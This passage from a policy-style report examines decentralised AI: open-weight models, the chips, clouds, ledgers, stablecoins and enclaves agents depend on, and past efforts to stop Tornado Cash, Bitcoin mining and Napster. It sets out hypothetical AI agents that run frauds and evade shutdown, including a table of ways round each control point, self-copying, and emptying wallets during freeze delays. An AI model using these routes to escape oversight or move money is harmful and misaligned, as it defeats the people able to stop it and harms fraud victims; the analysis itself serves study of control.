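The machine also needs some memory for the text it is working on. A mixture-of-experts model runs faster than its size suggests because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, but all of them still have to be in memory. Marin's model, for instance, uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token.

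Training a model with 72 billion parameters by the usual method takes over a terabyte of memory, so each of Covenant's participants needed eight large chips, even though one chip can run the model. Rahman prices an older 80-gigabyte chip, the A100, at $7,000 and adds 64 per cent for the rest of the server. A machine that can hold a trillion parameters would therefore cost about $92,000. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a small company or a successful fraud gang could.

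People can also run a model together. BigScience's *Petals*, an older volunteer project, splits a model across many home computers and passes each request from one to the next. It generates up to 6 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is fast enough for a chatbot but slow for an agent that has to reason at length before each step.

The hardware needed to run a model depends as much on the number of users as on the model's size. One suitable machine is enough to run one agent, but serving a million customers or running thousands of agents at once takes a lot of specialised chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that these chips are usually in large clusters where governments can intervene. Open release therefore lets many people run a model, but far fewer can run it on a large scale.

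### Why nobody can take back a released model

Publishers cannot recall an open-weight model because every download is a complete copy that people can copy again. At 100 megabits per second, a 36-gigabyte model takes about 48 minutes to download, and a 500-gigabyte model takes about 11 hours. Once people have copies, deleting the original page only makes new downloads harder.

Hu and Rong cite a 2026 review by Casper and colleagues that lists sixteen unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The review concludes that filters, usage rules and central monitoring give no reliable protection, because these models "can be modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly". A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block it for all its customers, but with an open-weight model the company can only publish a safer version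 and hope that people switch.

Old copies of a model remain just as capable after better models appear. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers today will still be able to do so next year, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to match scores that closed models achieved earlier. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar overall lag of about four months, based partly on the length of tasks that models can complete. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

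These delays give governments and companies some time to prepare. If a closed model shows a new ability to break into computers, defenders may have about six months to fix the weaknesses it finds before anyone can download a model with similar skills. But the estimates are averages over many tests, so a particular ability could spread sooner.

None of this closeness comes from decentralised training. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of important open-weight models that includes Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Companies with access to large clusters trained these models and then chose to publish the weights. The most capable decentralised AI therefore starts with a single company's decision to publish. A government can try to influence that identifiable company beforehand, through chip controls or release rules, but after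 publication it has to deal with everyone who has a copy.

The supply of strong new open models could also shrink if a few companies stopped releasing them. Long predicted in 2024 that they would stop, arguing that nobody can keep giving away something that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make. Hu and Rong expect the releases to continue because companies that can't match the leaders' spending can still attract developers by publishing their weights. The evidence from 2026 so far favours Hu and Rong. If the releases did stop, people could keep running and altering existing models, but new open models would have to come from donated clusters like Marin's or networks like Covenant's. The gap to closed models would then probably grow from months to years.

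## What does decentralised AI depend on, and who controls those things?

A downloaded model does nothing until someone loads it onto a chip, powers the chip and connects it to the outside world. If the model is to run as an agent, someone also has to pay for all this. Each of these requirements is a possible control point, where some party can refuse, slow, watch or end what the agent does. The table lists these control points, from the chip factory to the social media account.

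| What an agent needs | Who holds it | What they can do | How a system can get round them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | ASML (chip-printing machines), TSMC (manufacture), Nvidia (design) | Refuse to sell new chips | Use older, second-hand or gaming chips |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Cut off a site, and notice a very large one | Spread the machines over many small sites |
| Data centres and cables | Property and telecoms companies | Unplug machines or drop connections | Use another building or route |
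| Internet access and a web address | Internet providers and domain-name registrars | Disconnect a customer or suspend an address | Change provider or register a new address |
| A cloud host | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Hetzner and others | Close the account and hand over records | Move to another host or a home computer |
| A decentralised compute network | Machine owners, and whoever runs the marketplace | Switch off a machine, exclude owners or withhold payment | Rent from another owner or network |
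| Proof that an enclave is genuine | Intel, AMD and Nvidia | Stop vouching for a machine | Use another maker's chips or do without proof |
| A ledger | Validators and the developers of their software | Halt the ledger, ignore an account or move its coins | Move the money to another ledger in time |
| Usable money | Exchanges and stablecoin issuers | Identify customers and freeze funds | Hold other coins and trade without an exchange company |
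| Model files | Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub | Delete the page | Keep a copy or use file-sharing |
| An audience | X and other social platforms | Suspend accounts or limit posting | Open new accounts or change platform |

Every entry in the last column takes time or money, and alternatives can be less independent than they look. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes a chain in which an agent relies on a model, a data provider, a wallet operator and perhaps other agents, each of which may rely on somebody else's cloud. An agent with three payment services has no real backup if all three run in the same data centre.

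### Chips, power and connections

The bottom of the supply chain has the fewest suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make about 90 per cent of those chips. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. Kryś and colleagues note that this memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

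*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) measures concentration through business ties between companies from November 2022 to October 2026. It uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the companies' shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score, so 0.25 corresponds to four equal companies. Ties in computing and hardware scored 0.054, which corresponds to about 18 equal companies, compared with 28 for models and 38 for data. These figures understate some dependencies, because a company like ASML can have few business partners and still be impossible to replace.

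Chip makers have little influence over chips they have already sold. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, or a government tightened chip export rules, a fraudster's existing graphics card would still work. Either change would matter more to someone who wanted to train a large model or launch thousands of agents.

Electricity companies, similarly, can spot many graphics cards at one site more easily than the same number spread across many places. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) estimated that miners of Pearl, a cryptocurrency mined on ordinary graphics cards, used 112 megawatts, with computing power equal to about 320,000 gaming cards. A utility would notice that much demand at one site, but a single card draws about 350 watts, far less than a kettle.

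Cutting internet access affects everyone in an area and may barely affect a global network. When Kazakhstan's government shut down the country's internet in January 2022, Bitcoin's total computing power fell by roughly an eighth, but the network kept running. Web addresses are easier to target. In May 2025 attackers hijacked the address of Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange built from smart contracts. The contracts kept working, but users who typed in the address reached the attackers' site, and Curve had to move to a new address.

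### The clouds beneath the networks

Blockchains have many validators, but many of them rent space from the same few companies. In August 2022 the research firm Messari reported that 95 per cent of Solana's nodes (the computers that keep its ledger) were in commercial data centres. Of these, Hetzner of Germany hosted 42 per cent and OVH of France hosted 26 per cent. Amazon hosted more than half of the Ethereum nodes that ran in data centres.

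The hosting company Hetzner banned cryptocurrency nodes in its terms, and on 2 November 2022 it began enforcing the ban against Solana. About 1,000 validators went offline, with over 20 per cent of the network's stake. Stake is the coins that people lock up behind a validator, which determine how much its vote counts. Solana stops if more than a third of the stake is missing, so it kept running, and the validators moved to other hosts. If a second host with the same share of the stake had withdrawn that day, Solana would have halted.

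On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres started a cloud outage that lasted about 15 hours. It disrupted Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, and Infura, a service that many wallets use to read the Ethereum ledger. Some people who opened their wallets saw a balance of zero. More than a third of Ethereum's nodes were on Amazon's cloud, but Ethereum itself kept adding entries because most of its nodes were elsewhere. An AI agent that lost access in the same way as those wallet users would have been unable to spend its money, even though the ledger was working, unless it had another way to reach the ledger.

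The tools that agents use are even more concentrated. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) traced 76 working MCP servers and found 65 of them (85.5 per cent) on the network of one company, Cloudflare. The HHI was 0.736, nearly three times the study's threshold for high concentration. The sample is small, and Cloudflare may only relay traffic for some of these servers rather than host them, in which case they could switch to another relay fairly quickly. But while the servers depend on Cloudflare, a fault there can cut them all off. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare disrupted much of the web, including X and ChatGPT, for about three hours.

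### Who owns the machines for rent?

Decentralised compute networks are supposed to reduce this dependence on large companies. It is hard to say how far they do, because the available data on rentable graphics chips mostly cover prices and use, not ownership. Allen and colleagues call for independent measurements of these networks and warn that owners have reasons to misreport their hardware. For example, if the network pays more for well-connected machines, an owner might present one large machine as many small ones.

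The numbers the networks publish can be badly wrong. In April 2024 io.net tightened its checks after people had registered fake machines, and its count of connected chips fell from about 600,000 to 10,000. Some of the missing chips were real, but their owners had not installed the update.

One company may run the market even if thousands of people own the machines. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) separates four powers over a network: owning the computers, recording what happened, judging whether the work was good, and releasing payment. Decentralising one does not decentralise the others. The paper recommends opening up computer ownership first and leaving the other powers with an operator for now, because "a useful service needs someone answerable for delivery first". At that stage, a court can direct orders to the operator, who decides which machines may join and who gets paid.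 The network can survive the loss of any one operator only at the last stage, when several operators accept the same receipts and rulings.

An agent that rents machines also depends on a market it can't control. After Pearl launched in March 2026, its miners began renting cards on Vast.ai, a company that matches machine owners with customers. When better mining software came out in May, use of one popular card, the RTX 3090, rose above 95 per cent, and its median price went from 14.5 cents an hour to 27.6 in two weeks. The fraudulent agent in earlier sections uses a 27-billion-parameter model that fits in this card's memory, so its weekly rent would have risen from about $24 to $46, even though nobody was trying to stop it.

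### Counting owners and votes

Bittensor, the network that coordinated the training of Covenant-72B, is the best-studied case of concentration in decentralised AI. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the network had 128 active subnets, each a market for one AI task, and that its coin, TAO, was worth $3.4 billion in total. In each subnet, "miners" do the AI work and validators score it. Miners receive 41 per cent of new coins, validators 41 per cent and the subnet's owner 18 per cent.

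*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed 121,567 wallets in the 64 subnets that existed up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets could have formed a majority and so controlled who got paid. Miners' rewards followed their stake more closely than their performance.

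Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Their data end just before an upgrade that changed how Bittensor values its subnets. Wallets also don't match people one to one, because one person can have many wallets and an exchange can hold many customers' coins in a single wallet.

How concentrated stake appears to be depends as much on the choice of statistic as on the data. Lui and Sun report a median Gini coefficient of 0.99 for stake, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one wallet has everything. But the median Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) was 0.089, equivalent to about 11 equal holders, which competition authorities would consider unconcentrated. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) found the same contrast in two other cryptocurrencies, and showed that measurement choices could change the result for one of them by a factor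 of 21.

If 30 of 1,000 wallets hold equal shares of all the coins and the rest are empty, the Gini coefficient is 0.97 because most wallets have nothing, but the HHI is only 0.033 because no holder has a large share. A regulator who wants to stop the network needs the Nakamoto coefficient, which is 16 in this case.

Even a perfect count of who holds Bittensor's coin, TAO, would not show who can stop the network. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* explains that only approved validators may add entries to the network's ledger, and that holding TAO does not make someone a validator. An entry becomes final when more than two thirds of the validators' votes support it, so a third of the votes can block it. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the Opentensor Foundation holds the three keys that control upgrades, and TAO holders have no vote on the ledger.

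The foundation plans to change both arrangements. Validators would need backing from coin holders, and a group of at most 32 subnet owners and large stakeholders would review upgrades. But an upgrade would take effect unless at least 51 per cent of the group voted against it.

Control of the three keys is disputed. TAO fell by 15 per cent after Covenant AI made accusations against co-founder Jacob Steeves. The next day, Steeves denied that he could suspend payments to a subnet, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. His denial cannot be checked against the documentation, which gives the number of keys but not how independent their holders are.

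Networks that let coin holders vote often end up with concentrated power too. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied online organisations whose members vote with coins. It found that voting power becomes concentrated when members have to register their coins, lock them up, or hand their votes to a delegate. Designers introduced these three common rules to improve security or participation.

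On Solana, about 600,000 accounts assign stake to validators, but *Does Delegation Deliver?* (2026) found stake far more concentrated among these accounts than among the validators. The Solana Foundation's programme to support small validators assigns 5.7 per cent of the stake. Such a programme can make the list of validators look more diverse while giving one organisation influence over many of them.

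### Ledgers that stopped, and coins that moved

Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, according to Allen and colleagues, while some other blockchains have had several. In some of those cases people stopped the ledger on purpose. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* reports that a thief began emptying Bittensor wallets through a malicious software package at 7.06 pm on 2 July 2024. Bittensor's foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7.26, and by 7.41 it had cut the validators off from the rest of the network, which halted all transactions. By then the thief had taken about $8 million.

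Validators can also refuse to process transactions from particular accounts. In May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and moved about $60 million of it to Ethereum. Sui's validators then ignored every transaction from the thief's accounts, which froze the remaining $162 million. A week later, validators and other coin holders with 90.9 per cent of the stake voted for an upgrade that moved the frozen coins without the thief's signature. The validators refused together, and nobody imposed the economic penalties that Hu and Rong expect for such refusals.

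Ethereum's users did something similar in 2016. A thief exploited a fault in The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, and took 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the thief from withdrawing the money for about four weeks. In July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The theft stayed on the ledger and only the balances changed, although people often call this a reversal. A minority refused the new software and kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the coins. Users who disagree with an intervention can therefore continue on their own copy of the ledger, although in this case most of the money and developers stayed on the changed version.

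More recent cases involve smaller networks. In November 2025 Berachain's validators halted their blockchain after an attack on an exchange running on it, and recovered about $12.8 million. In December an attacker stole about $3.9 million on the Flow blockchain and moved much of it elsewhere before the validators could act. The network then went into read-only mode, according to Value The Markets' *Flow Blockchain Faces Security Breach and Implements Fix*. The Flow Foundation first proposed returning the whole ledger to its state before the attack, but dropped the idea when businesses that moved coins between Flow and other blockchains objected. Erasing several hours of history would also have cancelled honest payments, and left some people with coins on two ledgers and others with none.

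An agent that keeps its money on Sui or Flow is less independent than one that keeps it on Bitcoin, even if both hold their own keys. A key protects coins from anyone who acts within the ledger's rules, but it does not stop validators from changing those rules.

### Money that the issuer can freeze

Many agents use stablecoins, because most sellers don't want to be paid in a currency that can lose a tenth of its value overnight. Gong gives the example of x402, a Coinbase system that lets agents pay for online services in stablecoins. But Tether and Circle, the companies that issue the two largest stablecoins, can block any address from moving their coins. The coins remain visible in the wallet, but whoever holds its key can't spend them.

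The compliance firm AMLBot counted 7,268 addresses that Tether froze between 2023 and 2025, holding about $3.3 billion. Circle froze far fewer, 372 addresses holding about $109 million, partly because it generally waits for a court or government order. In January 2026, Tether froze about $182 million in five wallets in a single day.

Stablecoins also depend on ordinary banks. Circle had $3.3 billion of its reserves in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed in March 2023, and its dollar coin briefly traded below 90 cents.

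An agent can avoid stablecoin freezes by holding ether or bitcoin, or by converting its stablecoins into them as soon as it is paid. It then risks a fall in their price, and it may still need an exchange company to convert them into ordinary money for anyone who wants to be paid that way. Exchanges that run on smart contracts don't require identification, but they only trade one cryptocurrency for another.

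### What the attacks on sealed chips showed

The strongest claims about unstoppable agents depend on secure enclaves. Hu and Long write that agents already run in the wild "with no human able to reach in and stop them". Hu and Rong argue that the owner of a rented machine "literally cannot know what computation they are hosting", and that even the chip's maker has no remote access to an enclave. But in autumn 2025, two groups of researchers showed that people with physical access to a machine can see a good deal of what is inside its enclave.

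An enclave encrypts whatever it stores in memory. The researchers placed a device between the processor and the memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same place in the same way, so patterns in the traffic revealed secrets, including the attestation key, which a chip uses to prove that it is genuine. An attacker with that key can run any program outside an enclave and sign a statement that it is running inside one.

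*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a detailed assessment by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the WireTap attack, published on 30 September, worked on an older type of Intel enclave in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment. The WireTap researchers used a forged proof to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain for private data, and received the secret that the network's privacy depends on. According to the same assessment, TEE.fail, published on 28 October, took about 15 minutes and worked on newer hardware. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail affected the latest Intel and AMD enclaves and broke the proofs for Nvidia's AI chips.

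Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves were never meant to resist attackers with physical access, and neither planned a fix. Intel cannot repair the weakness with a software update, so existing chips will always have it. Secret Network told its users that their funds and data were safe and stressed that an attacker needed access to a machine. On the day of the first attack, Phala (2025) announced that it was shutting down its older Intel enclaves and moving to newer ones, which it described as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". Four weeks later, TEE.fail defeated the newer type.

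Phala also reassured customers that a restricted group of gatekeepers held the network's master key, and that no new gatekeeper had joined since the network started. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a network known for letting anyone contribute a machine relies on a small, fixed group to hold its most important secret. WireTap recommends that other networks also stop admitting machines from just anyone.

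The proposed repairs would make enclaves safer, but they would also let data-centre companies decide which machines a network can accept. Intel has designed a way for a data centre to sign a statement that a particular chip is on its premises. A network could then accept only machines that a trusted company vouches for. The Ritual engineer notes that Google's usual proofs don't yet include such a signature, so a machine in somebody's basement can produce a proof that looks the same.

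An agent becomes harder to shut down with each copy it makes of itself, but if every copy holds the same private key, each machine is another place from which someone could steal it. Suppose the owner of each machine has a 2 per cent chance of extracting the key. With 50 copies on machines belonging to different owners, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one owner gets the key and takes the agent's money. The agent could split the key so that several machines have to cooperate on each payment, but payments would then be slower, and losing too many machines would lock the funds.

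Researchers have also defeated enclaves without opening them. HGI's *When Trust Becomes a Vulnerability* describes attacks in which the machine's operator gives separate copies of an enclave conflicting versions of the ledger. In tests on Phala, Secret Network and a third system, Ten, these attacks could make a system ignore payments it had already accepted.

The chip makers may have more direct access. The Ritual engineer thinks that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the basic keys of every processor they sell. If so, a government could secretly order a chip maker to hand over the keys and a cloud company to hand over the encrypted data. The engineer calls this speculative. Even if it is possible, it would help little against an agent on a machine that nobody has found.

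The machine's owner can stop an agent without any of these attacks by turning off the power. Allen and colleagues distinguish between keeping a computation secret, protecting it from tampering and keeping it available. Enclaves are designed for secrecy and tamper protection, but not for availability. Even Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch, although Hu and Rong write in *Sovereign Agents* that the developers could not terminate its agents.

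The attacks do not let the police see inside every enclave either. An investigator has to find the right machine, take possession of it and employ people with the skills to carry out the attack. On most rented machines, the enclave will still keep out the owner, who has no reason to attack it.

### Powers that nobody uses, or uses too late

A control point may exist without anyone choosing to use it. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Some people called for another change to Ethereum's balances, but its developers refused. Bybit's chief executive later said the thieves had moved 72 per cent of the stolen ether through THORChain, a network for swapping coins between blockchains. Three of THORChain's validators voted to suspend trading in ether, which was enough to stop it, but others overturned the decision within minutes. The validators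 were earning fees on every swap, and many believed the network should serve everyone.

Ethereum's users have also refused to help honest owners. In 2017 a programming accident locked more than 500,000 ether belonging to users of the Parity wallet, and the following year a majority in a vote opposed an upgrade to release it. A community that accepts large losses to avoid setting a precedent is unlikely to intervene against one small fraudulent agent.

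A company that can freeze funds can also act too late. Tether's staff freeze an address by submitting a request on the blockchain and then confirming it, and anyone can see the request before it is confirmed. In one case that AMLBot examined, the two steps were 44 minutes apart. AMLBot calculated that owners of targeted addresses had moved about $78 million during such gaps since 2017. An AI agent that checks the ledger every minute would have time to empty its wallet in a gap that long.

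Some interventions hurt far more people than they target. Bittensor's foundation stopped everyone's transactions to stop one thief, and Hetzner cut off about 1,000 validators that it had not accused of any crime. Companies may be reluctant to do this to their customers, and a company that does it repeatedly gives people a reason to move to a supplier that won't. But bypassing a control point can also hurt people. When a fraudulent agent moves its coins before Tether can freeze them, the people it cheated lose their best chance of getting their money back.

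How useful a control point is depends on what its holder needs to know. The owner of a rented machine, the internet provider and the electricity company can stop the agent that sells fake investments only if someone tells them which machine it is on. X and the stablecoin issuers don't need to know this, because the agent has to show its account and payment address to every potential victim. They can suspend the account and freeze the address within hours of the first complaint, although the agent may open new ones. An agent that breaks into computers and asks nobody for money doesn't have to show anyone an account or payment address, so stopping it depends much more on finding the machine.

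## What happened when states tried to stop other decentralised systems?

Companies that could stop a system may refuse, or may act and find that its users have gone elsewhere. Earlier attempts to stop decentralised systems are the best evidence of which outcome to expect. American record companies sued music-sharing networks from 1999 onwards. Police forces and security firms fought botnets, China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022.

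Each of these systems resembles a part of decentralised AI, though none was an AI agent. People copy model weights much as they copied songs. Running models requires electricity and income, as mining Bitcoin does. An agent that broke into computers to run itself would be a botnet. A smart contract that an agent left behind would be as hard to remove as Tornado Cash.

### How Tornado Cash hid payments

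Anyone can follow a payment on Ethereum's public ledger from one address to the next. Tornado Cash, which three developers launched in 2019, broke the trail in four steps:

1. The user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a smart contract, along with a scrambled version of a secret number.
2. The contract records the scrambled number and keeps the coins in a pool with everyone else's.
3. Later, the user sends the contract a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the user knows the secret behind one of the unspent deposits, without revealing which one.
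4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to a new address of the user's choice.

A new address has no ether to pay the network's fee, so many users had a middleman, called a relayer, submit the withdrawal and keep a small cut.

The privacy depends on how many people have paid into the pool. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the example of a pool into which 1,000 addresses have each paid 1 ether. An observer then has a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit. If only one person has paid in, the observer knows whose money it is. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to alter the contracts, but they could not guarantee that people would keep using the pool.

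On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. A Dutch court later traced $1.2 billion to 36 thefts and put the total at $2.2 billion on a wider count, according to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024).

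Users rushed to leave Tornado Cash. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that 230 of them withdrew 48,900 ether on the day of the announcement. Tornado Cash's main websites went offline, some exchanges blocked coins that had passed through it, and major wallets disabled it or displayed warnings. But its contracts kept running, and people with enough technical skill could still use them directly.

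### How far did use fall?

Brownworth and colleagues counted transactions on Ethereum from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, so overall use fell by about 72 per cent. The number of new addresses making deposits each week fell by about three quarters.

Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, followed Tornado Cash on Ethereum and two other blockchains until June 2025 and reported a bigger fall, of more than 90 per cent within a month. They measured the fall on Ethereum from an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week. That can't be the average for the whole period before the sanctions, because at that rate users would have made all 202,000 Ethereum deposits in the paper's table in about a year. If the figure describes an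 unusually busy period, it exaggerates the fall, so the 72 per cent is a safer estimate.

The two studies also disagree about how much ether stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances recovered after the initial rush and that every pool except the one for 100-ether deposits held more on average than before the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools once held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking. But their table lists 40,088 deposits and 38,794 withdrawals for the 100-ether pool, which leaves 129,400 ether there. With the other three pools, the total was about 148,000 ether in June 2025, so Brownworth and colleagues' account is more believable.

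Tornado Cash therefore lost most of its traffic but kept much of its ability to hide where funds came from. Users who wanted a given number of other people to deposit before they withdrew their own funds had to wait nearly four times as long as before.

The fall may have had causes other than sanctions. Dutch police arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, in the same week, and the data cannot separate the effects of the two events. Cryptocurrency prices had also dropped sharply earlier in 2022. Neither study could track users who switched to other ways of hiding money, though at least one rival, Typhoon.Network, had only a tiny increase in deposits and withdrawals that August.

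The sanctions may have had the least effect on the worst offenders. In March 2024 Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, reported that the North Korean hackers whose thefts had prompted the sanctions were using Tornado Cash again. They had moved to another mixer, Sinbad, but it had operators and servers, and the authorities had seized it a few months earlier.

### One builder in ten was enough

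A payment from Tornado Cash also has to get onto Ethereum's ledger. Specialised businesses called builders assemble transactions into batches, or blocks, and validators choose which block to add next. Before Ethereum adopted this arrangement in September 2022, the mining group Ethermine had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than anyone else, but it stopped processing them after the sanctions.

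Twelve builders produced about 79 per cent of the blocks that Brownworth and colleagues studied. As a group, these builders kept accepting Tornado Cash transactions for nearly a year, and the share of blocks containing these transactions rose. In August 2023 a Texas court upheld the sanctions, and most of the large builders quickly stopped accepting them. Titan, one of the twelve, then handled almost all the Tornado Cash transactions that the group still processed. It had built about 10.6 per cent of Ethereum's blocks since it started.

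Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. A Tornado Cash user would wait about two minutes on average if one block in ten were open to them, and 20 minutes if one in a hundred were. Refusals by builders are therefore only a nuisance unless every builder refuses, which would amount to a ban. Brownworth and colleagues call this dependence on so few builders fragile, though Titan's withdrawal might have encouraged someone else to take its place.

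Fees were lower on average in blocks with Tornado Cash transactions than in blocks without them, so Brownworth and colleagues conclude that those who accepted the transactions did so on principle rather than for profit. The timing of the change in 2023 suggests that many builders had been waiting to find out what the law required.

### Two courts, two opposite lessons

In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. American sanctions law lets the government block foreigners' property. Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the court did not consider the contracts property, because nobody can own a contract that nobody can change, remove or keep others from using. The court added that the sanctions did not prevent the North Koreans from collecting their money. It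 did not decide whether the government may sanction contracts that somebody can still change, or Tornado Cash as an organisation.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to the *Notice* (2025) its lawyers filed with the trial court. The Treasury referred to "novel legal and policy issues" in its explanation, quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, and did not say that Tornado Cash was harmless. The body of the study by Cristodaro and colleagues reports that use had not picked up three months later, although the abstract mentions a partial recovery. Either way, most former users did not return after the sanctions ended.

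The Dutch court rejected unchangeable code as a defence. In May 2024 it sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He had argued that he could not prevent abuse of the contracts. The court replied that Tornado Cash worked the way its developers had made it work, and that if Pertsev had wanted a means of acting against abuse, he should have built one in. This ruling gives developers a reason to include a means of control, whereas the American ruling gives them a reason to leave out all such means, since a contract that somebody controls may still count as property.

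Neither developer's case had ended when the latest reports appeared. Pertsev left pre-trial detention in early 2025 to prepare an appeal. *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him, reports that the court had not set a date for the hearing by mid-2026 and that it might take place in 2027. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, another of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on two other charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. In spring 2026 Storm was asking the judge to overturn the conviction, while prosecutors wanted a second trial on those two charges.

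### Did punishment have any purchase?

The number of new Tornado Cash depositors fell by about three quarters, which suggests that many people who would have tried the service decided not to. Hu and Rong argue that deterrence failed because punishment had "no causal purchase on the running code". They are right about the code, but the number of new depositors is a better measure of deterrence.

The evidence better supports what Hu and Rong say about prison. Traffic was already low and stable when the Dutch court sentenced Pertsev, and the studies report no further collapse afterwards. His arrest may have contributed to the early fall, but the prison sentence seems to have changed little about how people used the contracts.

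Ordinary users need websites, wallets and exchanges and worry about breaking the law, while state-backed thieves have the skill to use a contract directly and are already breaking it. Sanctions of this kind should therefore work better against an agent that sells fake investments to the public than against one that launders money for professional criminals, because victims of the investment scam have to find and pay the agent through ordinary services.

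### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to solve a computing puzzle, and the winner adds the next block to the ledger and collects new coins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about 75 per cent of the network's computing power in September 2019 and 44 per cent in May 2021. That month, the Chinese government announced a crackdown. Provinces ordered mines to close and told power companies to cut off their electricity.

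Bitcoin's total computing power fell by about half within two months. Every 2,016 blocks, the network resets the difficulty of the puzzle that miners solve, so that a new block appears about every ten minutes. On 3 July 2021 the difficulty fell by 28 per cent, the largest drop in Bitcoin's history. The remaining miners earned more coins for the same electricity, which encouraged them to expand. By December the network had recovered its earlier computing power.

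Many miners shipped their machines abroad. The American share of mining rose from about 17 per cent in April 2021 to 38 per cent in January 2022. Kazakhstan's share more than doubled by August 2021, but power shortages there then drove some miners out.

The Cambridge estimates for China fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22 per cent in September. So much equipment could hardly have returned in a month. The Centre locates miners by the internet addresses they use to connect to mining pools (groups that share their winnings). It concluded that many miners had stayed in China and hidden behind foreign addresses until they felt safer. The zeros were probably wrong, and the later figures are also uncertain, because miners can still disguise their location and the data come from pools with well under half of the network's computing power.

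In November 2025 Reuters reported that mining was growing again in China, partly in Xinjiang, which has more electricity than it can send elsewhere. Hashrate Index, which tracks the industry, put China's share at 14 per cent. The share had been 44 per cent in May 2021, but the whole network had grown about sixfold since the ban. On these figures, miners in China were doing nearly twice as much computing as before, though newer machines need much less electricity for the same amount of computing.

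China's ban on Bitcoin mining closed the largest and most visible mines, and much of the industry moved to other countries. The ban did no lasting damage to Bitcoin, and some mining continued in China. If one country banned running AI models, some operators could similarly move their machines abroad while others hid theirs, provided other countries accepted the machines.

### Music sharing after Napster

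Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy songs directly from each other's computers, but Napster's servers kept the index of who had which song. Record companies sued, and in 2001 an American appeals court held that Napster could be liable because it knew about the copying and could block users from its index. Napster shut down its service that July.

Without the index nobody could find anything, so the shutdown was complete. But people kept sharing music through other services. The research firm Webnoize estimated that people downloaded about 3 billion files through Napster's four largest successors in August 2001, slightly more than through Napster at its peak that February. Some successors had no central index. Record companies later defeated several of the firms behind them, including Grokster and LimeWire, by showing that the firms had encouraged illegal copying.

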